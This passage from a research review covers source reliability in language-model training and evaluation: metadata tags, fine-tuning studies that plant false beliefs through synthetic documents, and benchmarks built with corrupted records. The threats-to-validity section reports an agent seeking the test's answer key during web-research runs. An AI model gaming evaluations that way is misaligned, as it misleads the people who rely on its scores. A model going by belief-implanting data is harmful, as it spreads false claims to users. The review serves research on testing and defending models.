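| Name of the website | 56.7 |
| A random string for each website | 56.7 |
| A topic of two or three words, written by another model | 56.6 |
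| Only the ending of the address, such as "org" | 56.2 |

The model given the website's name did as well as an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. The random strings worked equally well, so Gao and colleagues conclude that showing the model which documents belong together is enough.

However, the random strings don't rule out learned trust. The tags in the alias experiment were also random strings, and the model learned how much to trust them from the surrounding text. The topic labels are better evidence against learned trust, because a label such as "technology leader biography" produced nearly the whole gain without identifying a source.

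Fan and colleagues trained models of similar size on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, and compared full web addresses, topics and a quality score. Only the addresses sped up learning. With them, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. The advantage appeared when test prompts included five worked examples, but almost vanished without them (46.9 against 46.7). Adding the quality score to the address cancelled the gain. They also tried MeCo's schedule and found no improvement, perhaps because they used different data and testing software.

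Their quality score was a weak test of whether reliability information helps. It measures how educational a page is, not how accurate it is, and the collection included only pages rated 3, 4 or 5. *Beyond URLs*, a follow-up study by Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), used the same score without rounding it to a whole number, and this time it sped up learning.

| Text before each document | Average score on nine tests |
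|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Quality score, rounded | 46.6 |
| Quality score, at least ten times finer | 47.3 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Five new symbols with no set meaning | 47.1 |

In the last row, the same five symbols came before every document. They gave no information about any particular document, yet they produced 40% of the gain from addresses. A full address also often summarises the page, which helps a model predict the words that follow. The researchers think this explains why the addresses lowered the training error so quickly.

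Some developers of large models now give models information about each document during pretraining. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model that uses 11 billion parameters for each token, describes putting a document's type, language, subject and source before its text. The stated purpose is to make prediction easier and training more efficient.

### Other uses of provenance

Information about a text's origin can help a model even when every source is reliable. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) studied questions whose correct answer depends on the country, such as when the school year starts. They trained models on news articles with or without the web address, country and continent. They then asked each model 1,700 questions twice, naming a different country each time, and counted how often it favoured the right answer for both countries.

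| Model size | Trained without origins | Trained with origins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

The gains are modest. In tests of predicting news text, the web address alone produced most of the gain, and no label made up for leaving a continent's articles out of the training data. A model with this ability might recognise that a British and an American laboratory report use different units. But *MAPLE* doesn't test whether a model can favour true claims over false ones, because both countries' answers are correct.

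In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues trained a model to name the document a fact came from. They gave every pretraining document its own identifier, then fine-tuned the model on examples that gave both an answer and the identifier of its source. To check whether the model could do this beyond those examples, they tested it on documents that had appeared only in pretraining.

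Training a model to name its sources would help a nurse who wants to check a dose, because she could look up the document. However, the model could still learn a false dose from a forum and correctly name the forum as its source. The training makes errors easier to trace, but doesn't teach the model to learn less from bad sources.

### Faster learning or better judgement

Most of these results measure how much a model learned from a given amount of text, and none compares how much it learned from reliable versus unreliable sources.

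MeCo's ten tests include TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The model trained the ordinary way scored 35.2 and the MeCo model scored 38.5. But ordinary training on 50% more text raised the score to 37.8, so most of MeCo's improvement may come from faster learning. Each score comes from a single training run.

Gao and colleagues also put web addresses before the test questions. On a test of common sense, the MeCo model answered 54.7% of questions correctly with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model seems to have learned that correct answers are more common on the trivia site than on 4chan, although the trivia address may also have helped because the site's pages look like a quiz.

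The model used this knowledge about sources to imitate them. To show better judgement, it would have to prefer the trivia site's claims when the prompt contains no address. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning invented claims to the two addresses in the pretraining data and asking the model about them afterwards.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, came close to such a test. For each false claim, they wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as fact, mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. The 24 claims ranged from believable news to a false law of gravity.

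They then had another model rewrite the documents in three versions, one with real and respected people and institutions, one with invented ones, and one with none. This made no difference to how strongly the model believed the claims. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened belief a little on some tests. Belief depended more on whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly.

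### Documents marked as false

Slocum and colleagues added a disclaimer to the top of every document, warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also pointed out which parts were false. Both versions weakened belief in the most absurd claims, such as those about the law of gravity, but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones.

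When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models noticed the disclaimers and recognised that the text was false, but they didn't apply this while learning.

*Negation Neglect* (Mayne et al., 2026) measured the problem by training models on documents that made invented claims but warned that they were false. The models' rate of belief in the claims rose from 2.5% before training to 88.6% after. Training on the documents without the warnings raised it to 92.4%, so the warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase.

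Negation mostly worked when it was part of the sentence itself. "Patients do not take methotrexate daily" teaches a model something different from "Patients take methotrexate daily" placed under a heading that calls the page false, probably because the model still learns to predict every word of the sentence under the heading. Anyone who trains a medical model on withdrawn guidelines should therefore rewrite or remove the withdrawn advice, since a banner at the top will probably not help.

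Even a negative sentence may not be enough for a small model. Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced their random tags with "is" and "is not", and skipped the earlier stage of questions and answers. When asked who an alias was, the model gave the person in the definition more often after "is" than after "is not". But the wording made no difference to its answers about the person's life, such as which country they lived in.

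One of Slocum and colleagues' variations did prevent the model from believing the false facts. They trained it on conversations in which a hidden instruction listed the facts, called them false, and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer stated the false facts. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary beliefs.

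The model may also have had less to learn, since it could copy the facts from the instruction. That can't be the whole explanation, because the longer disclaimer also summarised the facts and didn't stop the model from believing them. The format mattered too, since the same kind of instruction weakened belief but didn't remove it when placed above ordinary documents.

### Why tags helped and warnings did not

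Implicit meta-learning is compatible with the failure of warnings, because a model can trust one source less than another and still believe nearly everything that both state. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared two sources and found that the model learned somewhat less from one of them. It still learned from the false definitions with the unreliable tag, and these definitions slightly lowered its scores in the first stage. Mayne and colleagues instead measured how much models believed in total, and their warnings also reduced belief slightly.

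A small discount is of little use when a claim appears many times. Suppose a reader treats each document as almost worthless, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.01 in favour of its claim. If the reader takes 1,000 such documents as independent, the combined ratio is

$$1.01^{1000}\approx 21{,}000$$

A document that calls its own claim false should have a ratio of 1 or less, so that repetition never makes the claim more believable. Slocum and colleagues generated all the documents for a claim from one description, so a careful reader would count them as a single source.

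The training data also differed in whether it showed that the unreliable source was wrong. In the experiment with tags, the model had to answer questions that contradicted the false definitions, so believing those definitions made its predictions worse. The documents with disclaimers came with no such questions. Suppose a page opens with a warning and then repeatedly states that cakes bake at 450°F. A model can learn to predict "450" after a warning, or it can learn that cakes bake at 450°F. It would predict the page equally well either way, and nothing else in the training penalises it for learning the false claim.

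If this explanation is right, a model should learn to heed warnings once it has seen that they are accurate. An experiment could combine the two methods:

1. Train a model on many invented claims, some with warnings, together with separate questions whose answers show that the claims with warnings are false.
2. Train it on documents about new claims, with and without warnings, but with no questions.
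3. Measure its belief in the new claims, and compare it with that of a model that skipped the first step.

If belief in the new claims that carry warnings fell from around 89% to near the original 2.5%, the missing feedback would explain most of the failure. If belief barely fell, repetition would be the more likely cause. Varying the number of documents per claim from one to several thousand would test that. Some true claims should carry mistaken warnings, to check that the model can still learn these claims when the questions support them.

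Making models larger may not solve the problem without such training. Implicit meta-learning grew stronger with size, but Slocum and colleagues tested models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that belief in claims implanted through false documents was at least as strong in the larger ones.

### When the tag is always right

Training can also make a model trust a tag too much. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which a high "reward" score always marked the right option. When the researchers moved the high score to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Models trained without the scores chose it 12% to 16% of the time.

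The nonsense word "Florp" worked just as well in training as "reward", so the word "reward" wasn't the cause. Telling the models to ignore the score didn't help. An ordinary test would have missed the problem, because without scores the models still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly.

Because the score was always right in training, training didn't reward the models for checking it against their own knowledge. Jia and Wu also trained one of the models on science questions where the score marked the right option only half the time. When the score marked a wrong option, this model followed it in 5% of cases, compared with 95% after training with a perfect score.

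## Designing tests with corrupted records

Jia and Wu showed that their models were too trusting by moving the score to a wrong answer. Tests with corrupted records use the same method, but a model can pass them for the wrong reasons. It may have memorised the right answer, trust whatever the prompt tells it to trust, or doubt everything. A good test includes cases where each of these habits fails.

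### Choices in building a test

Testers first decide which part of the record to corrupt.

| Part | Example in a methotrexate chart | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Value | "Daily" instead of "weekly" | Medical knowledge or other entries |
| Source | The patient's recollection, presented as the rheumatologist's letter | The real letter |
| Date | A 2016 medicine list with last week's date on it | Entries that mention a later change |
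| Logic | "Her blood count has fallen, so we are doubling the dose" | Knowing that methotrexate can lower blood counts |

A chart with a false source or date may still list every dose correctly. The model should then be less confident, but its answer doesn't need to change, so the test has to measure confidence or include a second record that conflicts with the first.

Test errors should vary in plausibility, because several sizes of error, as in ClashEval, are more informative than one. Some errors should be impossible to detect, like the 2.5 mg of bisoprolol. If a model flags those more often than the correct entries they replaced, the tampering has left a trace that a real clerk's mistake would not leave.

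The false text can come from an expert, a program or a language model. In the Mount Sinai study, physicians added false recommendations to discharge notes. A program can swap one value, which leaves the author's style intact. A language model can write a whole false document, but its style may be recognisable, so it should write the true version too.

Each corrupted record needs a clean version that is identical except without the error, like the pairs that Zhang and Beheshti took from MEDEC. The test also needs true records that correct the model's mistakes, to catch a model that ignores all records.

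A test can warn the model that records may be corrupted to measure what it can do, or omit the warning to measure the answers a nurse would get. *RAG-Stress* (2026) compares strict and soft instructions across fifteen systems. It measures the effect of false documents only on questions that a model answers correctly without any document. This makes it fairly clear that the document caused a wrong answer, but the method can't show how a model treats a document when it has no answer of its own.

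Finally, the testers define the outcomes. A model summarizing a record may state a false entry as fact, attribute it to the record, flag it, omit it or replace it without saying so. These outcomes matter very differently to a patient, and marking each summary "right" or "wrong" would hide the differences.

### The SMeL Test

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), short for Synthetic Media Literacy, tests whether models have basic media literacy. It sorts sources into three classes. Trustworthy sources, such as encyclopedias and respected newspapers, have editors who review factual claims. Potentially trustworthy sources, such as forums and blogs, mix facts with jokes and propaganda. Objectively untrustworthy sources are fictional or have no named author.

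GPT-4o wrote documents in the style of seven sources: *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, *The New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan, a fan fiction site, and unsigned conspiratorial texts. The documents described invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so no model could already know the answers. Each carried a web address, and the prompt mixed them with irrelevant web pages. There were three tasks:

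1. **Ignoring dubious sources.** Only an untrustworthy document contains the answer, for example a fan fiction story that mentions an agency's budget. The model should reply that it doesn't know.
2. **Resolving contradictions.** A reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures. The model should give the reliable one.
3. **Active filtering.** The model writes a factual summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, each with a fact that the other lacks. It should leave out the unreliable document's fact.

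Every prompt included an instruction to judge the sources and discard the less trustworthy ones. The table gives failure rates as percentages. The first three columns are averages over 4chan, fan fiction and the unsigned texts.

| Model | Answered from a dubious source | Missed the reliable figure | Used the dubious source in a summary | Used Reddit in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 17.3 | 30.9 | 70.6 |
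| o4-mini | 97.4 | 3.5 | 31.2 | 73.3 |
| o3 | 99.7 | 6.1 | 47.9 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 62.6 |

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B failed in 93% of cases on the first task and 30% on the second. All of these models are well over a year old.

The first two columns show that o3 nearly always chose a better source when it had one, but answered from fan fiction when it had nothing else. All the models could say which sources were better when asked. So they seem to use source quality to choose between answers, but not to decide whether any answer is good enough. The scoring may exaggerate this a little, because it counts every failure to abstain, presumably even a reply that openly attributes the figure to a fan fiction story.

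The summaries show how a dubious fact gets into a text even when nobody asked for it. In one case, Gemini's reasoning began with a note that fan fiction is not a factual source and needs caution. Its draft then mentioned grants for local projects, and its final summary included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that existed only in the story.

Ahdritz and Kleiman report that models trained to reason did much better on all three tasks. But on summaries, o3 did worse than GPT-4o in 11 of the 12 pairings of sources. Perhaps o3 wrote longer summaries that included more facts from both documents, which testers could check by fixing the length. The Reddit column is also hard to interpret, because Reddit is only "potentially" trustworthy by the researchers' definition and nothing in the prompt contradicted its fact.

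A second version of the contradiction task used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site. A model inserted a harmless detail into both articles, with a different value in each. Gemini failed to give Reuters's version in 24% of cases, compared with 9.3% for the invented documents. But it replied "I don't know" in 22% of cases, so it gave the wrong detail in at most about 2%. When asked about one refusal, about the colour of Colin Powell's shirt, it explained that the articles conflicted and that the Reuters one was more trustworthy. The researchers reasonably call this a failure to act on its own judgement, though a doctor would much rather have a model that abstains too often than one that adopts the false version.

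### RAMDocs

The SMeL Test never gives a model more than two relevant documents. RAMDocs, which Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, has 500 questions with 5.5 documents each on average, and mixes three kinds of trouble:

- Ambiguity: two people called Michael Jordan were born in 1963 and 1956, and a good answer gives both years.
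- Misinformation: a document on the same subject has a false answer, such as 1998, in place of the right one.
- Noise: some pages are irrelevant or of poor quality.

The questions have 2.2 right answers on average, and one to three documents support each right answer. A model therefore can't simply reject the answer with the least support. It scores a point only if it gives every right answer and no false one.

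The best result in the original paper was 34.4%, from a system in which copies of Llama 3.3 70B each defended one document in a debate. The same model scored 32.6% with all the documents in a single prompt. The newest results are in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026), which tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They scored between 14.0% and 21.6% on the first five documents, and between 14.2% and 22.8% when the model first picked the five most relevant. The models and prompts differ from those in the original paper, so the lower scores don't mean that models have got worse.

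Much of the difficulty behind these low scores is giving every right answer, rather than resisting misinformation. A model that gives only one of two right answers scores zero, even if it says nothing false. In the debate system, about 69% of the individual answers were right, twice the share of perfect responses. To isolate the effect of misinformation, Wang and colleagues took 200 questions with two right answers and added up to three false documents to each. This cut the single-prompt score by 46%.

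Lee and colleagues also noticed that a correct document comes first in 476 of the 500 sets, which helps any model that favours the first document it reads. Shuffling the documents lowered the unfiltered scores by only 1.4 points on average, though testers could easily have avoided the problem.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and discard too much evidence. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) reports that models tended to do this when they judged the conflicts in RAMDocs directly. A score that counted only false answers would have rewarded this behavior.

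### SealQA

For *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote questions for which ordinary web searches return conflicting or unhelpful pages, rather than planting errors themselves. The main set, Seal-0, has 111 questions that several models, including GPT-4.1, failed in all 10 to 15 attempts. The broader Seal-Hard has 254 questions. LongSeal mixes one helpful page with many misleading ones. When the helpful page came first, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 24.0% with 12 misleading pages to 3.9% with 30.

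GPT-5 scored 43.2% on Seal-0 in the original paper. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, give newer scores, some from their own runs and some from developers' reports:

| Model | Seal-0 score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51.5% |
| Glasseeker-9B (their own small model) | 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.3% |

With 111 questions, each score is uncertain by about nine points either way, so only DeepSeek's lead over the lowest scores is clear. The search set-up also affects scores. GPT-5 mini scored 41.4% in Pham and colleagues' test and 34.2% in ByteDance's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026). In *Seer* (2026), better guidance on how to search raised a 397-billion-parameter model's score from 31.5% to 40.5%.

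SealQA measures searching and reasoning as well as the weighing of records. GPT-4.1 answered only 48.0% of the Seal-Hard questions when given only the helpful page, so bad pages can't explain most of its failures. Five researchers with free use of Google averaged 38.8% on a sample of the questions. The clearest sign that bad records do harm is DeepSeek-R1's drop on Seal-Hard from 22.4% without search results to 11.0% with them.

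### ConflictScore

All three tests need an answer key. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose a measure that needs only a response and its documents. A language model splits the response into separate claims, then labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. If *D*⁺ is the number of documents that support a claim and *D*⁻ the number that contradict it, the two scores are

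$$\text{CS-C}=\text{share of claims with } D^+>0 \text{ and } D^->0,\qquad \text{CS-R}=\text{average of }\frac{D^-}{D^++D^-}$$

Lower is better for both. A document counts as support even if it backs only part of a claim, which favours sentences that report both sides.

Suppose an admission form lists methotrexate daily, two later notes copy it, and the rheumatologist's letter lists it weekly.

| Claim in the summary | CS-R |
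|---|---|
| "She takes it daily." | 1/4 |
| "She takes it weekly." | 3/4 |
| "The records disagree on whether she takes it daily or weekly." | 0 |

Openly reporting the disagreement gets the best score, as it should. But of the other two, the copied error scores higher, because the measure gives every document the same weight. The labels describe only how a document's text relates to a claim, and the formula doesn't account for who wrote the document or whether it is a copy. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest adding weights. If the form and its copies counted as one document with a weight of 1, and the letter had a weight of 4, "daily" would score 4/5 and "weekly" 1/5.

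In their one small trial of this idea, a model rated the documents' trustworthiness before revising its answers to questions about common misconceptions. Accuracy rose from 85.03% to 85.19%, or about one more right answer in 600. Showing models the conflicts without trust ratings helped more. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 88.96% when it was shown the conflicts, and to 86.78% when it was instead told to pay attention to the evidence.

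The measure may also penalise careful attribution. When GPT-5.4 mini wrote reports on disputed subjects, 51% of its claims were supported by some documents and contradicted by others, and detailed instructions to hedge and attribute lowered this only to 50%. The researchers suspect that the program splits a sentence such as "A reports X, but B reports Y" into two one-sided claims.

### False alarms when errors are rare

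Most tests contain about as many corrupted records as clean ones, but hospitals don't. Suppose a model flags 80% of corrupted charts and 20% of clean ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 80% of its flags are right. In a hospital with 10,000 charts, of which 2% are corrupted, the same model would flag 160 corrupted charts and 1,960 clean ones, so about 7.5% of its flags would be right.

| | Charts | Flagged |
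|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 200 | 160 |
| Clean | 9,800 | 1,960 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,120 |

Only 160 of the 2,120 flags are right, or about 7.5%. In general, if *b* is the share of corrupted charts, *s* the share of those that the model flags and *f* the share of clean charts that it flags, the probability that a flag is right is

$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

Reducing false alarms would make the model's flags much more reliable. If the false-alarm rate *f* fell to 1.6%, half of the flags would be right. Catching more errors would barely help, because even if the model flagged every corrupted chart, only 9.3% of its flags would be right.

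A flag that is right 7.5% of the time may still be worth having. In the earlier example, a missed error is a loss of 100 and a check is a loss of 1, so each check of a flagged chart prevents an expected loss of 7.5. But staff would have to check more than a fifth of all charts, and they might reasonably stop checking after a dozen false alarms in a row.

Tests therefore need many more clean records than corrupted ones. If a model flags none of 100 clean charts, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%, in which case only about 35% of its flags would be right in this hospital. If it flags none of 1,000 clean charts, the rate is almost certainly below 0.3%, and at least 84% of its flags would be right.

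### A test on the methotrexate chart

Learn2Discern paired sources and claims independently, and a test on medical charts can do the same. Testers could invent 200 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and write eight versions of each chart by combining three choices:

- The entry is "daily" or "weekly".
- It comes from the rheumatologist's letter, or from an admission form that a clerk filled in from the patient's memory.
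- The patient has only arthritis, or also a cancer for which daily methotrexate is a serious possibility.

Bayes' rule gives a target for each version. As before, suppose that 0.1% of patients with only arthritis take the drug daily, and 30% of those who also have the cancer. The letter has "daily" for 99% of the patients who take it daily and 0.5% of the others, and the form for 95% and 5%. (All these figures are invented.) The probability that the patient takes the drug every day is then:

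| Entry and illness | Letter | Admission form |
|---|---|---|
| "Daily", arthritis only | 17% | 2% |
| "Daily", arthritis and cancer | 99% | 89% |
| "Weekly", arthritis only | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| "Weekly", arthritis and cancer | 0.4% | 2% |

A model that copies records writes "daily" without comment throughout the top two rows. One that always gives the textbook schedule writes "weekly" even for the cancer patients. One that treats every record as unreliable flags the weekly entries for patients with only arthritis, and one that accepts whatever a doctor writes accepts "daily" in the letter for both illnesses.

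The design also measures how far each factor moves the answer. The likelihood ratio of a "daily" entry is 198 in the letter and 19 in the form, so moving the entry from the letter to the form should lower the log-odds by log(198/19), or 2.34, for both illnesses. Adding the cancer should raise the log-odds by 6.06 for both sources. Comparing the model's shifts with these values can reveal that its answers move in the right directions but much too little, which a rank correlation would miss.

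Each chart needs at least two separate runs, one in which the model estimates the probability and one in which it writes a summary for a nurse, because models often fail to act on what they can state. The prompt should give the sources' error rates in half the runs and only name the sources in the rest. A model that does well only when given the rates can use them to weigh sources, but can't tell from a source's name how reliable it is.

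With 200 patients, the share of summaries that flag a given version is uncertain by up to seven percentage points either way. The eight versions of each patient's record are not independent, so the analysis should compare them within each patient.

These 1,600 charts can't measure false alarms in a hospital, because half of them contain the error "daily". Measuring them requires a second set of several thousand charts with errors at a realistic rate.

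### Threats to validity

A model may already know the answers, which testers can check by asking the questions without the records. When *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search* (2026) did this, six leading models answered 11.2% of its questions correctly, partly by guessing at yes/no questions. An agent with web access may also find the answer key. Pang and colleagues audited agents on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and found that one, Agents-A1, tried to reach material about the test in 11.2% of its runs. It got 91.6% of those questions right, but only 46.5% once the researchers blocked such pages. Testers can prevent both problems by inventing the patients and keeping their charts off the web.

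Machine-written text can reveal which record is false. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that leading models can tell human from machine writing from a single sample. If people wrote the true records and a model wrote the false ones, a model could pass the test by recognising the style. Templates cause a similar problem. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) describes a Chinese-English test, based on RAMDocs, on which a program using only fixed rules got a perfect score. The researchers' own system had beaten single prompts to a language model, but it did worse than those prompts after they reworded the documents to remove the cues. Running a simple rule-based program on a test before any model takes it is an easy way to find such cues.

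Language models also grade many of these tests, and they make mistakes. SealQA's grader agreed with human graders on 98% of 100 answers, which is good enough for scores around 50% but not for rare events. If a model really adopts 1% of false entries, and the grader mislabels 2% of answers in each direction, the measured rate is

$$0.01\times0.98+0.99\times0.02\approx 3\%$$

or three times the true one. The answer key can be wrong as well. When Liu and colleagues examined 50 apparent errors by their conflict detector, 28 turned out to be mistakes in the key, such as outdated answers. People should therefore read every case that the grader marks as an adoption, along with a random sample of the rest.

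Blatant errors can reveal that the chart is a test. Ahdritz and Kleiman noticed that models sometimes suspected that the invented facts in their documents were fictional. If one chart contains a potassium of 41 mmol/L, a discharge before the admission and a nonexistent disease, the model may start looking for errors in a way it wouldn't on an ordinary ward. Testers can give it less reason to do so by using mistakes from real incident reports, putting at most one in each chart and leaving most charts free of errors. They can also ask the model afterwards, in a separate prompt, whether the chart looks like part of a test, and compare the results for the charts it suspected with the results for the rest.
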